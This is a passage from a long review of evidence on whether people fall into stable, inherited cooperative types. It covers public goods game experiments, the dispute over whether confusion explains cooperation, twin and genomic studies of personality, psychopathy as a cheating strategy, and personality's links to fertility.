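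At a frequency-dependent equilibrium, all types should earn the same, because a type that earned more would spread until its advantage disappeared. But as with animals, the decisive test is whether a type does better when it becomes rarer. Houser and Kurzban did not compare each type's earnings when it was rare and when it was common, although the mix of types in their groups varied by chance. They used this variation to predict total contributions instead.

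The researchers also chose the payoffs. If each token in the pot had returned 0.4 cents instead of 0.5 and contributions had stayed the same, free riders would have earned about 11 cents more than cooperators. A return of about 0.63 cents would have made their earnings equal. Nothing suggests that people typically get a return of 0.5 from cooperating in daily life, or that their ancestors did.

Money earned in a 90-minute session is a poor proxy for reproductive success. Outside the laboratory, people choose partners, acquire reputations and depend on relatives, all of which can change how much they benefit from cooperating. They can also learn to drop a strategy that is doing badly, so earnings may become equal within a lifetime without selection on inherited differences. The Economist called it a long stretch from equal success in a laboratory game to equal success in reproduction.

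Similar results from other games have the same limits. *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* fitted a model with cooperators, defectors and conditional cooperators to two experiments in which people played a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. In simulations of the model, the three types had practically the same distribution of earnings. But in one of the experiments, cooperation lasted longer at the start, which favoured defectors.

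### The same people months later

Personality requires consistency beyond a single session. In 2012 Stefan Volk, Christian Thöni and Winfried Ruigrok reported an experiment in which the same people completed the strategy method three times over five months. *The Variability of Conditional Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (Gächter, Lee and Sefton, 2022) reports that half of the participants showed the same type every time, and that 71 per cent of that half were conditional cooperators.

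Some of this consistency could arise by chance, because one type is so common. If 60 per cent of people were conditional cooperators on any given day, 20 per cent free riders and 20 per cent something else, and everyone drew a new type at random each time, 23 per cent would still show the same type three times. About half of the real participants did so, roughly twice that share, while the rest changed type at least once.

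Other studies that Gächter and colleagues review had mixed results. In a 2008 study, only 37 per cent of participants chose the same strategy in five successive public goods games, although earlier choices helped to predict later ones. Two others found that conditional cooperation became less common when people played a prisoner's dilemma again, in one case over three months. A fall in the average does not rule out stable personality differences, since the most cooperative people may remain the most cooperative while everyone cooperates less.

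Alexander Peysakhovich, Martin Nowak and David Rand tested this kind of consistency in 2014 with more than 1,400 people. Those who gave more in one cooperation game tended to give more in others, and the correlations were about as strong when the decisions were made an average of 124 days apart. Cooperative players also described themselves as more helpful and did more in a task where helping took effort. But cooperation was not correlated with punishing people who broke norms. Peysakhovich and colleagues concluded that people have a general, lasting "cooperative phenotype", meaning a willingness to give something up to benefit others.

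### The same people in different games

People with a lasting willingness to cooperate may still act differently in different games. Gächter and colleagues had 138 US residents play eight versions of a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first and the other responds. In every version, two cooperators got 500 points each. A second mover who defected against a cooperator got 600 or 800 points, while the cooperator got between 20 and 180. Participants stated in advance how they would respond to each possible first move, and learned no results until the end.

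Only 26 per cent of participants used the same strategy as second mover in all eight games. Half of these always defected, and half always cooperated if the first mover did. The other 74 per cent changed strategy at least once. They were more likely to cooperate when defecting gained them less or harmed their partner more.

A stable preference can produce exactly such changes. Suppose a second mover dislikes earning more than the partner, and each point of advantage feels like a loss of β points. If defecting gives the second mover T and the partner S, cooperating is better when

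β > (T − 500)/(T − S).

With S at 90, this threshold is about 0.20 when T is 600 and 0.42 when T is 800. Someone with β = 0.3 cooperates in the first game and defects in the second, although their preference has not changed. Across the eight games, the threshold ranges from 0.17 to 0.48, so only people whose β lies outside this range would look like fixed types.

In 2016 Julia Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues looked for such rules without deciding in advance what they should be. They had 541 visitors to a games festival in Barcelona play many two-person games with varying payoffs, including prisoner's dilemmas and snowdrift games. A computer program then grouped people who made similar choices:

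| Group | Share | Apparent rule | Choice in a snowdrift game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envious | 30% | Avoid earning less than the partner | Defect |
| Pessimists | 21% | Choose the action with the better worst outcome | Cooperate |
| Optimists | 20% | Choose the action with the better best outcome | Defect |
| Trustful | 17% | Nearly always cooperate | Cooperate |
| Undefined | 12% | No clear rule | Varies |

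In the snowdrift game, a pessimist clears the snow because the worst result of digging is having to dig alone, which is still better than staying stuck. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same person defects. An observer who saw only one game would call the pessimist a cooperator or a defector, depending on the game. The experiment thus supports the idea that people follow consistent rules across situations, even when their actions differ. It does not show whether people keep the same rules over time, because each person took part in only one session.

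Human conditional cooperators also differ from the responsive individuals in Wolf and colleagues' model, who do the opposite of their partner's last move in a snowdrift game. People in public goods games mostly give more when others give more, although any contribution in a single game lowers the giver's own earnings. Matching would make more sense as a habit from repeated dealings, where others may return a favour or refuse one.

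### Cooperating with computers

People might also match others because they think it earns them more money. *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments* (Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West, 2016) tested this by having people play the usual game with three computers. The participants knew that the computers contributed at random and that no other person would benefit.

The 72 participants still divided into the familiar types: 50 per cent were conditional cooperators, 21 per cent free riders and 29 per cent something else, according to ZME Science. Their behaviour with computers correlated with their behaviour with humans, and those who misunderstood how to maximise their earnings cooperated more. Burton-Chellew and colleagues concluded that the types might differ in how well they understand the game rather than in how much they care about others.

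The much larger experiment in Lausanne had each of its 845 participants fill in the table twice, once for human partners and once for computers:

| | With humans | With computers |
|---|---|---|
| Average contribution, out of 20 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Conditional cooperators | 76% | 69% |
| Free riders | 10% | 17% |

Of those who cooperated conditionally with humans, 86 per cent did so with computers as well. Only 7 per cent of all participants cooperated conditionally with humans and gave nothing to computers, as a fair-minded person who understood the game should. The wording and layout of the task did not explain the result. Some participants received a table already filled with zeros, and 70 per cent of them still changed it to give something to computers.

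Confusion may also explain why cooperation declines. People may start out mistaken about how to earn the most, then learn from their payoffs to give less. In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, contributions fell most when players could see their own payoffs, whether or not they could see what others gave. In *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, Burton-Chellew and West compared the two explanations using data from 237 published games, and the results again favoured learning.

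### Replies to the charge of confusion

Granulo and colleagues gave about half of their participants an extra paragraph explaining that contributing nothing would maximise their own income whatever the others did, and that the group would earn most if everybody contributed everything. Of those who read it, 67 per cent were conditional cooperators, compared with 60 per cent of the rest. The average single contribution was 8.0 tokens out of 20 among those who read it and 9.2 among the rest.

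If confusion caused most cooperation, the explanation should have greatly reduced it. But the sample was small, and the experiment could reliably have detected only a drop of nearly 4 tokens or more. The extra paragraph also did not improve answers to test questions about the game, so some participants may have skimmed it or not absorbed it.

In *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained people more thoroughly before they played with humans or computers. Participants had to answer every quiz question correctly to continue. They then contributed significantly more with humans than with computers, and the share of each type also differed. Wang and colleagues concluded that social preferences matter more than confusion when people play with humans, and suggested that people who still gave to computers might be following a social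 norm.

Two published comments disputed this. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, pointed to a question from the 2016 study about whether the contribution that earns a player the most in a round depends on what the others contribute. It does not, but 74 per cent of the participants in Wang and colleagues' second experiment got this wrong, even after passing the quiz. Wang and colleagues had relied on a different question, about the most profitable contribution when the others gave 30 units, which no more than 4 per cent had misunderstood. Some people may therefore know the right answer for one fixed case but still believe that their own contribution can influence what others do in the same round.

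Wang and colleagues found no significant link between wrong answers and types, but Strømland and colleagues noted that 72 people were too few to detect one. Toke Fosgaard and others had earlier studied 2,042 people. About 40 per cent gave wrong answers to a similar question, and the shares of the types differed substantially between those who understood and those who did not.

Fosgaard and Wengström (2024) objected in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior* that Wang and colleagues could not show that their training had reduced confusion, because they had no comparison group with ordinary training. People also gave substantial amounts to computers even after the training. Wang, Li and colleagues maintained in *Reply to Strømland et al* that experimenters should minimise confusion and not use it to explain cooperation.

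In *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, only 2.8 per cent of participants said they had not fully understood the task, and leaving them out did not change the results. This does not settle whether the others understood it, because someone who is confidently mistaken will report no difficulty.

Shen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond a binary theorizing of prosociality*, reject a simple choice between the two explanations, and the evidence supports their view. Confusion clearly inflates the apparent number of conditional cooperators, at least if the term implies a concern for others. Yet people treat humans and computers somewhat differently, even after careful training. No experiment has reliably produced a group of people who fully understand the game, so the size of the difference among such people is still unknown.

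Selection acts on what people do, whatever their reasons, so for behavioural types the distinction between a mistake and a habit matters more than the motive. Someone who matches others everywhere, and does so with computers out of habit, has a lasting way of behaving that could affect reproduction, whereas someone who has misread the instructions may behave quite differently outside the experiment. The Lausanne researchers accept that people may carry cooperative instincts or learned norms into games with computers, but point out that they could do the same in a single game with strangers. Peysakhovich and colleagues found a link between behaviour in games and helping outside them, which suggests that mistakes are not the whole explanation.

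### Distinct types or differences of degree

Sorting people into types does not show that types exist. Houser and Kurzban's method assigned 81 of 84 players to a category, but any straight line would have fitted one of its three categories unless it fell from above 25 tokens to below 25. A player who always gave 24 tokens counted as a free rider, while one whose contributions rose from 24 to 26 counted as a reciprocator. Houser and Kurzban acknowledged that the cut-off was arbitrary.

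Even the free riders, the group that looks most like a distinct type, could result from a continuous trait. In Zurich, 13 of the 44 students wrote zero in every row. Nobody can contribute less than zero, so if selfishness varied smoothly, everyone beyond a certain point would still give exactly nothing and form a sharply defined group. Perfect matching may likewise attract people with somewhat different preferences because it is an easy rule to follow.

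How researchers measure social preferences also affects which types they find. *The Many Faces of Human Sociality* estimated how much weight people gave to others' earnings and to returning kind or unkind acts. It allowed for several types but found no purely selfish one. A person can care a little about others and still contribute nothing when they get back only 0.4 tokens for each one they contribute.

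*Co-evolution of behaviour and beliefs in social dilemmas* (Gavrilets, Tverskoi and colleagues, 2024) describes individual differences in terms of how much weight people give to material gain, their own sense of what is right, and their expectations about other people. Participants in China and Spain made one decision a day for four or five weeks in games about sharing a resource or avoiding a collective loss. On average, they gave the most weight to their own sense of what was right and the least to material gain, but the weights differed between individuals. Such weights can vary continuously, although researchers may find it useful to group people whose weights are similar.

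Behaviour outside the laboratory seems to fit the standard types less neatly. *Observational evidence that economic reciprocity pervades self-organized food co-operatives* tracked who helped whom across successive food orders. Many members had a usual role, such as giving more help than they received or the reverse, but switched roles between orders. Those who mostly received help sometimes gave it, and those who mostly gave help still received it in most orders. The study describes these roles as probabilistic patterns instead of definite categories.

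Some models, including the trust game and the continuous snowdrift game, can produce sharply separate types. To look for such a split in people, researchers would have to observe each person many times, in situations where contributions did not cluster at zero. Existing experiments are consistent with a continuous tendency to cooperate, which people express through a few common rules. The rule a person appears to follow depends partly on the game.

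## Twin, genetic and fitness studies in humans

People differ in how they cooperate in laboratory games, and some of these differences last for months. If selection maintains several inherited types of cooperator, children must also tend to resemble their parents.

Twin studies estimate how much of the variation is genetic. Identical twins have the same genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the variants in which people differ. If both kinds of twin grow up in equally similar surroundings, identical twins should be more alike only to the extent that genes matter. In the simplest version,

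heritability = 2 × (correlation between identical twins − correlation between fraternal twins).

If a trait's correlation is 0.40 between identical twins and 0.25 between fraternal twins, doubling the difference gives a heritability of 0.30. The twins' shared environment accounts for another 0.10 of the variation. The remaining 0.60 comes from everything that makes even identical twins differ, including their mood on the day of the test and misread instructions. The formula overestimates heritability if parents and friends treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect the trait.

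### Twins in economic games

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. In 2007 Björn Wallace, David Cesarini, Paul Lichtenstein and Magnus Johannesson had 329 pairs of Swedish twins play for real money. They attributed 42 per cent of the variation in responders' behaviour to genes, according to National Geographic's *Genes affect our likelihood to punish unfair play*. The twins' shared upbringing mattered little. The researchers detected no genetic influence on proposers' offers, as Reuter, Felten and colleagues note in *The influence of dopaminergic gene variants on decision making* (2013).

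Rejecting a low offer in the ultimatum game punishes unfairness, and Peysakhovich and colleagues found that punishing and cooperating were uncorrelated. The trust game measures something closer to cooperativeness. One player decides how much money to send, the experimenter multiplies it, and the other player decides how much to return. In 2008 Cesarini and colleagues estimated that genes accounted for 20 per cent of the variation in the amount sent among Swedish twins and 10 per cent among American twins. For the amount returned, the estimates were 18 per cent in Sweden and 17 per cent in the United States. These estimates were imprecise, and the interval for the amount sent in Sweden ran from 3 to 38 per cent.

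A later twin study of the ultimatum game, *Substantial Heritability Underlies Fairness Norm Adaptation Capability and its Neural Basis*, has the same problem. It reports a heritability of 0.41 for responders' initial standard of fairness (95 per cent interval 0.18 to 0.59). When the analysis also allowed for a shared upbringing, the lower limit fell to 0.01.

Hiraishi, Shikishima and colleagues (2015), in *Heritability of decisions and outcomes of public goods games*, asked twins how much they would contribute at each level of contribution by others. Heritability was fairly small at every level, but greater when the others gave more. This fits the types economists have found, because free riders and conditional cooperators both give nothing when nobody else contributes, and differ only when others are generous.

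Studies of trust disagree more sharply. *Genetic Influences Are Virtually Absent for Trust* (Van Lange, Vinkhuyzen and Posthuma, 2014) found almost no genetic influence among about a thousand twins and siblings. *Exploring the Genetic Etiology of Trust in Adolescents* (Wootton, Davis and colleagues, 2016) estimated a heritability of 57 per cent for trust in people generally, among more than 7,000 British twins. Results can also depend on how a game frames the decision. In *Trust is heritable, whereas distrust is not*, female twins chose either how much of their own money to send to a partner or how much of the partner's money to take. Genes partly explained how much they sent but not how much they took.

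Heritability estimates for broad personality traits are more consistent. Fieder and Huber (2026), in *Increasing homozygosity is associated with a less open personality*, cite a meta-analysis of more than 100,000 people that put heritability at about 40 per cent. Twin studies gave higher estimates than family and adoption studies.

The lower heritability estimates for the trust game may reflect how cooperation is measured rather than a weaker genetic influence. A personality questionnaire averages many answers, while a game may record a single decision. If lasting differences between people accounted for only 40 per cent of the variation in that decision, a heritability of 18 per cent would mean that genes explained 45 per cent of those lasting differences.

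Genes may also affect personality indirectly. If strong or attractive people learn that boldness benefits them, boldness will run in families because strength and attractiveness do. In *Specialised minds*, Adam Hunt and Adrian Jaeggi report that, in a test of this idea, attractiveness explained only a small part of the variation in extraversion.

### What DNA can add

Heritability does not show why genetic differences persist, but the rival explanations predict different kinds of variants. Mutation–selection balance predicts rare harmful variants and effects of inbreeding, whereas some forms of balancing selection keep variants common. A few common variants with moderate effects would be easy to find in large studies.

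In *Maintenance of genetic variation in human personality* (2012), Karin Verweij and colleagues tested these predictions with genomic data from more than 8,000 people. Common variants together explained an average of 7.2 per cent of the variation in four personality dimensions, compared with about 30 per cent for all genetic influences in twin, family and adoption studies. The team inferred that most of the remainder came from rare variants or from combinations of variants whose effects do not simply add up. More inbred people also had less socially desirable scores on three of the four dimensions, which fits mutation–selection balance, as does the small contribution of common variants.

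Fieder and Huber looked for effects of inbreeding on personality in about 7,800 people from Wisconsin. They measured how much of each person's genome consisted of long stretches in which both copies were identical, which usually means the parents had a common ancestor. People with more of these stretches were less open, agreeable and conscientious. But people one standard deviation higher on this measure scored, on average, only 0.042 standard deviations lower in openness and 0.028 lower in agreeableness. Inbreeding therefore accounted for less than 0.2 per cent of the variation in either trait.

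Fieder and Huber controlled for ancestry, sex and year of birth, but not for education or family background. Small, close-knit communities might produce both more marriages between distant relatives and children who are less open. Even if the effect is genetic, it indicates only that some harmful recessive variants influence personality, not that they cause most of its variation.

Studies of common variants have become much larger. Power and Pluess (2015), in *Heritability estimates of the Big Five personality traits*, studied 5,011 people and found significant effects of common variants on neuroticism and openness, but not on extraversion. *Robust inference and correlates from genetic associations with personality* (2026) combined 46 groups, with 611,037 to 1.14 million people for each trait, and identified 1,260 variants associated with personality. Common variants explained 4.8 to 9.3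 per cent of the variation in each trait, or 9.3 to 13.3 per cent for questionnaires of typical reliability. Comparisons within families gave similar results, so differences in upbringing between families are unlikely to explain them.

Each variant has a tiny effect. *Robust inference and widespread genetic correlates from a large-scale genetic association study* (Schwaba, Clapp Sullivan and colleagues, 2025), a preprint of the same study, put the median effect of the main extraversion variants at 0.009 standard deviations. One copy would move an average person from the 50th percentile to the 50.35th. If both versions of such a variant were equally common, it would explain 0.004 per cent of the variation in extraversion, and about 2,300 like it would be needed to explain 9.3 per cent. Most variants have even smaller effects. Schwaba and colleagues estimated that about 16,000 independent variants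 influence each trait.

### What the genetic architecture implies

These results rule out a simple genetic switch, like the supergene of the ruff, as the main cause of differences in broad personality traits. A common variant that shifted a trait by a tenth of a standard deviation would explain 0.5 per cent of the variation, and a study of 600,000 people would almost certainly detect it. Human personality therefore looks unlike the outcome of van Doorn and Dieckmann's simulations, in which disruptive selection concentrated the variation in a few genes.

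There is little sign of assortative mating for personality, which could also keep types apart. Schwaba and colleagues estimated genetic correlations between spouses of 0.01 to 0.04 for the five traits, compared with 0.37 for educational attainment in an earlier study. When mating is nearly random and thousands of genes affect a trait, most children of very different parents will be intermediate.

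The evidence is less decisive about why the variation persists. Many of the variants lie in or near genes that are active in nerve cells and rarely carry severe mutations, probably because selection removes them. Schwaba and colleagues took this as evidence that selection acts against variants that affect personality, and thought it seemed inconsistent with balancing selection. But small changes in a gene's activity can do little harm even if the gene is essential for building a brain. Genes associated with cognitive ability and psychiatric disorders show the same pattern, so selection may be removing mutations that damage the nervous system rather than favouring any particular personality.

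Frequency-dependent selection on a trait would also be hard to detect in individual genes. If agreeable people did better wherever they were rare, selection would act on their overall agreeableness, but only very weakly on a variant that raised it by a hundredth of a standard deviation. The variant's frequency could drift while the distribution of agreeableness stayed much the same. Hunt and Jaeggi point out that frequency dependence can maintain a continuous range of types influenced by many genes.

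The contribution of rare variants remains uncertain because these studies mainly measure common ones. Common variants explain roughly 10 per cent of the variation, compared with the 40 per cent estimated from family-based studies. Rare harmful mutations could account for some of this gap, as could interactions between genes or overestimates in twin studies.

Genomic evidence is weakest for agreeableness, the broad trait closest to cooperativeness. Compared with the other broad traits, common genetic variants explained the smallest share of its variation, and its genetic effects were less consistent across countries and questionnaires.

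### Is psychopathy a cheating strategy?

A distinct cheating type might exist even if ordinary agreeableness varies smoothly. Psychopathy, a combination of callousness, manipulation, impulsiveness and lack of remorse, is the most discussed candidate. In 1995 the psychologist Linda Mealey proposed that some people, whom she called primary sociopaths, inherit a strategy of exploiting others. The strategy succeeds while most people are trusting, but does worse as cheats become common and others grow wary. Secondary sociopaths, in her account, turn to cheating in response to their circumstances.

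This theory has several points in its favour. Charm, deceit and a lack of guilt all help a person exploit others, so the traits fit together as Tooby and Cosmides would expect of an adaptation. Some psychopaths do well in careers where manipulation is useful. Full psychopathy is also rare. Hunt and Jaeggi cite figures of about 1 to 2 per cent of men and 0.3 to 0.7 per cent of women. They also describe a proposal by Matthew Gervais and colleagues that people with milder psychopathic traits defect selectively, while clinical psychopaths defect unconditionally.

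Some evidence also counts against the view that psychopathy is simply a failure of development. In 2001 Martin Lalumière, Grant Harris and Marnie Rice found that psychopathic offenders had fewer recorded complications around birth than other offenders. Their bodies were also more symmetrical, which suggests less disturbed development, but that comparison included only 15 psychopaths.

Evidence on reproduction is indirect. Shuyang Yao and colleagues reported in 2014 that Swedes with criminal convictions had more children than other people, and with more partners. This fits a strategy of seeking many partners and investing little in each child. But most offenders are not psychopaths, and children who survive in a modern welfare state might have died in earlier societies.

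Impulsiveness is a problem for the theory. Mealey's cheat weighs the gains from cheating against the risks, whereas many psychopaths act rashly and end up in prison. Brain injury, harmful mutations or a violent childhood could produce callous and reckless behaviour without selection for cheating. Psychopathy might also be the extreme end of ordinary variation. In a normal distribution, about 1 per cent of people are more than 2.3 standard deviations below average, so some people will be exceptionally callous even if selection never favoured callousness.

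The rarity of psychopaths is therefore weak evidence for frequency dependence, and may even be hard to explain that way. Suppose a cheat gains 10 units when nobody is on guard and loses 5 through retaliation. If cheats are to do no better than other people when they make up 1 per cent of the population, their gains must have halved by then. That fall seems too steep in a city of strangers. It is more plausible in a small community, where gossip about one cheat can warn everyone.

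### How rare can a specialist be?

Hunt and Jaeggi suggest that group size limits how rare such a type can be. They argue that negative frequency-dependent selection should keep at least one specialist in each group whose members compete for the same role. The minimum frequency in a group of G people is therefore 1/G. They use a group size of 165, the average for periodic gatherings of hunter-gatherer bands, which gives 0.6 per cent. They offer this figure as a starting point for research, not a firm cut-off.

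Psychopathy is close to the limit. Hunt and Jaeggi treat it as an adult condition, and about half of the 165 people would be children. At the prevalences above, the roughly 80 adults would include between 0.5 and 1.1 full psychopaths. The broader psychopathic personality, which affects perhaps 10 to 12 per cent of people, would easily exceed the limit.

However, the limit is doubtful. Suppose a lone cheat in a group has 10 per cent more children than other people, while a cheat who shares a group with another has 30 per cent fewer because everyone is on guard. If cheats are spread among groups at random, the gains and losses balance when a quarter of cheats share a group with another. Groups of 165 then contain an average of only 0.29 cheats each, so cheats make up 0.17 per cent of the population. Frequency dependence can thus maintain a type that is absent from most groups at any one time.

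Hunt and Jaeggi expect disorders such as psychopathy to include both harmful cases and milder forms that selection may have favoured. They argue that finding harmful mutations in some patients does not explain the other cases. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because its supporters can attribute any case with poor reproductive success to the harmful group. Researchers would need to define the adaptive group in advance, by its behaviour or genes, and then measure its reproductive success.

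### Who has more children?

Studies of ordinary personality have measured reproductive success more directly. In 2011 Markus Jokela and colleagues analysed two American surveys with 15,729 participants, one of them the Wisconsin study that Fieder and Huber later used. Extraverted, open and emotionally stable people had more children. Agreeableness was linked to having more children only among women.

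Studies in smaller societies have found a different mix of effects:

| Population | Personality and number of children |
|---|---|
| Rural Senegal (Alvergne and colleagues, 2010) | More children for extraverted men and for more neurotic women |
| Ache of Paraguay | More children for extraverted men; no clear effect of other traits |
| Tsimane of Bolivia (Gurven and colleagues, 2014) | Effects varied with sex and local conditions |

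Selection on neuroticism in women thus acted in opposite directions in Senegal and the United States. In Senegal, however, the children of more neurotic women in poor families were less well nourished, so more births may not have meant more surviving descendants. The Ache study, *Heritability and Fitness Correlates of Personality in the Ache*, was small, with 110 people describing themselves and 66 described by others.

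Vegard Skirbekk and Morten Blekesaune found in 2014 that neurotic Norwegian men had fewer children only if they were born after 1956. Access to contraception and changing expectations of fathers could alter the link between personality and fertility within a generation. For this reason, Hunt and Jaeggi warn that present-day fertility in rich countries may be a poor guide to past selection.

The American surveys also measured personality in middle age, when most participants had already had their children, and raising a large family may change how sociable or anxious people are. Repeated measurements that began before parenthood would help separate cause from effect.

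According to Fieder and Huber, Lindon Eaves and colleagues found that women had more children if they combined high extraversion with low neuroticism or low extraversion with high neuroticism. This pattern resembles disruptive selection, since two quite different personalities could both do well. But the result does not show whether either personality would do better if it became rarer.

### The missing test of rarity

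To test for negative frequency dependence, researchers would have to compare communities with different mixes of personalities. If z is a person's agreeableness and m is the average in that person's community, a simple model would be

number of children = a + bz + cm + dzm.

If agreeable people do relatively better where agreeableness is low, d is negative. The fertility studies above compared people with different values of z, and some compared different regions, but none estimated how the effect of z depended on the local mix of types. A negative d alone would not be enough to show that selection maintains personality differences, because frequency dependence can regulate a population's average behaviour without favouring distinct individuals over moderate ones.

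Researchers cannot assign people to communities as they assigned fruit fly larvae to vials, and communities that differ in personality also differ in other ways. People also choose where to live, and Schwaba and colleagues found that genetic scores for personality predicted the kind of neighbourhood British adults lived in. If extraverts move to prosperous cities, for example, both city life and the number of other extraverts nearby will affect how many children they have. It is also unclear whether the relevant community is a family, a village or everyone a person might cooperate or compete with.

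Studying a rare type such as psychopathy would require a very large sample. Suppose people have six children on average, with a standard deviation of three, and psychopaths have 1.2 more children where they are rare than where they are common. A study would need about 100 psychopaths in each kind of community to detect this difference reliably. Where psychopaths make up 1 per cent of adults, finding 100 would mean assessing about 10,000 adults.
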